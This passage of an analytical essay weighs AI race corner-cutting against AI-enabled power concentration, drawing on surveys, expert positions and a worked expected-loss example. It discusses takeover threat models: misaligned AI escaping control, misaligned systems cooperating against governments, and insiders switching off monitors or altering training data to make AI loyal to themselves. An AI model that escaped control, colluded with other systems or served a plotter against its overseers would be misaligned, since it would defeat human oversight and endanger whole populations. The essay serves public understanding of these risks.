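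The administration's position remained unsettled in November. Early that month, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

As of early December 2026, no federal law required a waiting period or gave an agency the power to stop training. Amodei called his November text "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, but these laws don't require them to slow down. Congress has yet to decide how far any federal law would override state laws.

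### Beijing's response

Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, as calling the plan an effort "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". He also says President Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's programme makes this reading easy. He wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment it can buy, and in Part 2 he backs three bills on such controls. According to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, on 3 December Congress was weighing stricter rules as part of its annual defence bill. The measures against China may therefore become law well before any measure that slows American companies, which would make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement.

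Amodei combines the two because a slowdown would be risky if China could use it to overtake the United States. Chip controls keep the American lead large enough to give up some of it for safety. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that worries about China are not a strong objection to slowing down. Because Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models, slower American progress would probably slow them as well. But nobody knows by how much, and a long American slowdown would give them time and a reason to develop methods that don't depend on American models.

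Beijing seems to take the danger seriously. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng.

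The United States and China have also taken one practical step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September and Amodei welcomed. Either government can use it to warn the other about an escaped system, but not to check how fast the other is training its next one. To check that, the governments would have to let inspectors into data centres they regard as vital to their security, or find a way to monitor each other's data centres from outside.

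## The conditions under which each danger is the greater

Which danger is greater depends mainly on seven conditions, and people who rank the dangers differently usually disagree about at least one of them.

| Condition | Corner-cutting is relatively greater if | Power concentration is relatively greater if |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | Careful developers would succeed where hurried ones fail | Alignment is easy |
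| Takeoff speed | Fast takeoff raises this danger, because it leaves less time to fix faults | Fast takeoff raises this danger too, because it turns a short lead into a huge one |
| Size of the lead | Small | Large |
| Number of close rivals | Several | None |
| Attack or defence | Attack is easier, so one escaped system can do enormous harm | Defence is easier, so a ruler with loyal AI is hard to remove |
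| Courts and legislatures | Strong | Weak |
| Visibility inside companies | Outsiders can catch a plotter but can't confirm that AI is aligned | Outsiders see very little |

### How hard alignment is

Haste adds the most risk when alignment is hard but possible. If alignment is easy, even a rushed developer will probably get an AI that does what it is told, and whoever commands it could rely on it to seize power. If no one can solve alignment, an AI takeover is the most likely disaster, whether or not developers hurry.

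If alignment is hard, a human takeover may also be less likely. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, argues that if developers could solve alignment only during a slowdown coordinated by the government, officials would be watching the companies closely enough to hinder anyone plotting a takeover. 80,000 Hours adds that people who worried about misalignment would use AI in fewer places, which would limit how much wealth and power its owners gained.

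A coup plotter's beliefs about alignment can matter more than whether it is actually solved. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says solving alignment would make a coup much more likely only to the extent that people knew about the solution. The worst case is alignment that looks solved but isn't, because it encourages plotters and leaves the AI dangerous.

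The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension in its own scenario. The chief executive's plot works only if developers can give AI the goals they want but nobody can reliably check what goals it has. He therefore couldn't reliably tell an AI that serves him from one that is using him, which might deter a cautious plotter, though probably not a reckless one.

### Takeoff speed

A faster takeoff makes both dangers worse because it magnifies a short lead and leaves less time for safety work. Suppose researchers need three months to study a new model. If each generation takes a year to build, they finish long before the next one arrives, but if each takes a month, the company has built three more by then and their results describe an obsolete model.

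Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if one company had a very large lead, the police and the army might find that only that company's AI was good enough to defend them against that same AI. Keeping several companies' AI about equally capable would prevent this, but she thinks it would be hard to arrange.

Someone who expects a fast takeoff has reason to worry more about AI, but which danger is greater depends on how hard alignment is. Speed mainly helps the leading developer dominate if alignment is easy, and mainly stops developers from correcting their mistakes if it is hard.

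### The lead and the rivals

A developer that is far ahead can take the time to be careful, but it can also ignore everyone else. The AI Futures Project's scenario in which a chief executive seizes power therefore assumes that one company and one country are far ahead.

The number of developers is a poor guide to which danger is greater unless the developers are close together in capability. Even ten companies can't do much to restrain a leader that is two years ahead of them, but a single rival two weeks behind can make the leader rush.

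Which danger is greater also depends on where the rivals are. A foreign rival creates as much pressure to hurry as a domestic one but can do little to protect a country's citizens from their own leaders. A country with one national project and a closely matched foreign competitor could therefore face both dangers.

Competition inside the leading country can help people elsewhere. Davidson argues that several American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down and spread some of the benefits. But a dictator in Washington could order all of them to charge extortionate prices, and other countries would have nowhere else to buy the best AI.

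In a September 2026 column in Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu argues that rivals can restrain each other. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them. But this is a single case from the end of a world war, and the United States didn't use the bomb again in the four years before the Soviet Union had one. Fear of retaliation can deter a government from attacking, but it can't stop a developer from accidentally losing control of an AI.

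### Attack and defence

If advanced AI makes attacking much easier than defending, one escaped system or one group of terrorists could do enormous harm, and every careless developer makes that more likely. If defending is easier, other people's AI can contain an escaped system. But a ruler whose AI already runs the army and police doesn't need to attack anyone, and strong defences would make that ruler harder to remove. An advantage for attackers helps someone plotting to seize power only if the intended victims don't have similar AI.

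Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to control hundreds of kinds of military equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot directly. To seize an army's weapons, a company would need its AI to keep all these systems loyal or easy to hack while military contractors reviewed the designs. He thinks this might be too difficult. That would make a company coup less likely, but it wouldn't stop a head of state who could give the army orders.

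Cotra is less confident about defence that relies on AI. Armies might all come to depend on AI to protect them from each other's AI, and developers would probably train these systems in similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even with different goals. An advantage for defenders therefore helps much less if alignment has failed.

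People's motives also affect how likely an attack is. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups above bioterrorism because many people want more power, while very few want everyone dead and nearly everyone in power wants to stop bioterrorists, though he said he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth. His reasoning suggests that misuse by outsiders is a weaker reason to fear corner-cutting than loss of control is.

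### Courts, legislatures and what outsiders can see

Courts and legislatures protect people more directly from a would-be dictator than from a misaligned AI. A judge can rule that an order is illegal but can't tell whether a model has hidden goals. Strong institutions can reduce corner-cutting through safety laws and lawsuits, but these work slowly and need technical evidence.

The balance therefore differs between countries. Davidson thinks that China and Russia are at very high risk of a takeover by their own leaders, who have already completed at least half of the necessary steps. He thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but it was written without robots in mind, so he isn't confident that its wording forbids an army of machines loyal to the president. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the Supreme Court tends to put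 the text of the law ahead of its intent, which makes this gap more dangerous.

Both dangers grow when outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies, but better visibility might not reduce them equally. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the problem seriously could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. This is plausible because a plotter has to do something improper, such as changing training data or switching off a monitor, and inspectors can look for traces of it, whereas misalignment can develop while everyone follows the rules. If inspectors gained real access to the companies, loss of control to misaligned AI would probably become the larger share of the remaining risk.

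### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare a world with several frontier projects to a world with one. In it, loss of control and unchecked human rule can't both happen, and loss of control counts as a loss of 1.

| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss of control | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Probability of unchecked human rule | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Expected loss if both are equally bad | 0.19 | 0.21 |
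| Expected loss if human rule is half as bad | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Several projects are better if the two outcomes are equally bad, and one project is better if human rule is half as bad. To find the point where the answer changes, let *r* be how bad human rule is compared with loss of control. The two arrangements are equal when

0.15 + 0.04*r* = 0.09 + 0.12*r*, which gives *r* = 0.06/0.08 = 0.75.

Merging the projects cuts the probability of loss of control by 0.06 and raises the probability of a human dictatorship by 0.08. The merger is therefore worthwhile only if a dictatorship would be less than three-quarters as bad as loss of control. People who have thought hard about whether a dictator would be worse than a misaligned AI still disagree, so they could easily disagree about the merger too.

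In the world with several projects, the total risk of loss of control is 0.15. If 0.09 of that would remain even without haste, corner-cutting adds only 0.06. Someone who thinks human rule is twice as bad as loss of control would weigh human rule at 0.08, and would therefore rank power concentration as a greater danger than corner-cutting, but still below loss of control as a whole.

A small change in one of these probabilities can reverse the result, and nobody can estimate them to within two percentage points. If better oversight lowers the probability of human rule under a single project from 0.12 to 0.10, the two arrangements are equal when human rule is as bad as loss of control (*r* = 1). If oversight lowers it to 0.08, a single project is better unless human rule is more than 1.5 times as bad as loss of control.

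A single project might not make human rule more likely. Davidson told AXRP that a centralised project designed with great care to prevent coups could carry less risk than the situation in 2025, because companies and heads of state faced so few checks. If the probability of human rule under such a project were below 0.04, the project would be the better option in the example, however bad human rule was. But Davidson thought several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

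### What the main positions assume

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment is so hard that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. A Lawfare review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes its central claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* argues that good intentions wouldn't help because current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. It adds that solving this problem would normally take a lot of trial and error, but a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, even though they ignored the manual.

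On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, power concentration hardly matters, because no dictator would keep control of the AI. Corner-cutting in the strict sense hardly matters either, because a careful developer would fail almost as surely as a hurried one. The race is dangerous mainly because it keeps people building AI. The two therefore want everyone to stop, and they think this might not be very hard once world leaders understood the danger.

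Developers have made current models cheat less, which is some reason to doubt that their chances are this poor. But it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because developers can still correct today's models when they misbehave.

Davidson assumes that alignment might well work, which leaves more room for human plotters. When he announced Forethought's report in April 2025, he called AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". In the AXRP interview that August, he ranked them second to AI takeover in importance but first as a use of additional effort. He had leaned towards the view that a human takeover would be worse, but he may have ranked coups second because a coup takes over one country and might stop there, while an AI takeover would affect everyone.

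His case for working on coups first depends on how much work others are already doing on each problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees that AI takeover is getting more attention, but calls it "still much more neglected than it should be". These claims are compatible, since a problem with a few hundred researchers can still need more.

80,000 Hours puts the dangers in the same order as Davidson's ranking by importance. In June 2025 it replaced its separate categories of problems with a more unified ranking (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). By January 2026, the list had power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third (reproduced in Small Wars Journal, 2026). The organisation is unsure whether power concentration would make other AI risks better or worse on balance. It also argues that a benevolent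 dictator is not the only alternative to catastrophe, because regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods could also reduce the other risks.

Rose Hadshar warned in *New 80k problem profile* that readers shouldn't treat her profile on power concentration as a consensus. Some people who worry about this danger most fear a company's chief executive, some a head of state, and others economic forces that nobody planned. Those who fear a head of state have more reason to worry about a government-run project than those who fear a chief executive do.

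Basu accepts that swarms of AI agents could turn against their makers, but considers it "more realistic" that a handful of super-wealthy people would use AI to set up a global police state. He proposes a special tax on the very rich, which might help if power came from wealth but would do little about a president or general who already commanded the AI.

Unlike most of the others, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will stay in control. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", from their blog AI Snake Oil in 2025, distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to be the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own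 tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be no sudden leap in AI capabilities that a misaligned AI or people plotting a takeover could exploit, and winning a race will bring no decisive advantage. They think the main harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make those harms much worse. Putting all frontier AI in one project would then be a serious mistake, because it would give up competition to prevent an unlikely takeover. They prefer resilience, or making society better able to cope with whatever goes wrong.

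The evidence for slow adoption is more convincing than the case against a fast takeoff. A hospital can take years to approve a new system, but an AI company doesn't need anyone's approval to use AI in its own research, as Anthropic already does. Slow adoption would delay mass unemployment and give voters time to respond. It would help less against a company that built a large lead in private.

### Published estimates

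The most direct comparison is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody added new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

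| | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.0–21.6% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe with cost-effective safeguards | 7% | 11% |

Without new safeguards, the experts saw no clear difference between the two dangers, since the ranges of their estimates overlap almost completely. They expected safeguards to reduce the danger from competition more than the danger from power concentration. One participant thought power concentration was hard to reduce because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. If the experts are right, power concentration could become the greater danger in a world that took moderately good precautions.

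But the study's categories match the two dangers only loosely. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of benefits, which can happen without anyone escaping legal control. "Competitive dynamics" is a cause of harm, and the study lists AI misalignment separately (at roughly 17% without new safeguards), so an AI takeover caused by a race could fit under either heading. In the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, authoritarian lock-in, or a loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

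Most other surveys ask about only one broad outcome. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event. The difference doesn't show that researchers had changed their minds, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, answered more than two years later, and was asked a slightly different question.

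Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of those tournaments counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the question from the 2023 survey. Almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause, ahead of competitive pressures, organisational failures and malicious use. The models probably repeat opinions from their training data, so their answers don't count as 241 separate judgements. The causes also overlap, because competitive pressure could be the reason that developers lost control.

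Individual estimates vary even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include a dictatorship as well as an AI takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 50% chance of extinction after humans lose control of superintelligence.

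There are fewer estimates for a human takeover. In August 2025, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same. He called the coup figure "very made up". He explained it by supposing that a coup would have to get past two obstacles, such as an executive's reluctance to do something so extreme and the difficulty of making it work, with a 40% chance of getting past each. Together these give 16%, and he added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a company or a head of state could stage a coup.

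Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming there is no AI takeover. The overall chance is then 1.2–12% for someone who thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely, and 1.8–18% for someone who shares Davidson's estimate of 10%. The figures also leave out takeovers by heads of state and by groups, so they are not directly comparable with an estimate of AI takeover.

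None of these figures measures how much risk corner-cutting adds, because that requires comparing the risk when developers have close rivals with the risk when they don't. A survey could ask the same experts how likely each outcome is by a given date, first if the race continues and then if a slowdown is enforced. The two scenarios in Saeri and colleagues' study come closest to this, but the researchers deliberately left the safeguards vague, so one expert may have imagined a binding limit on the pace of development and another a few more tests.
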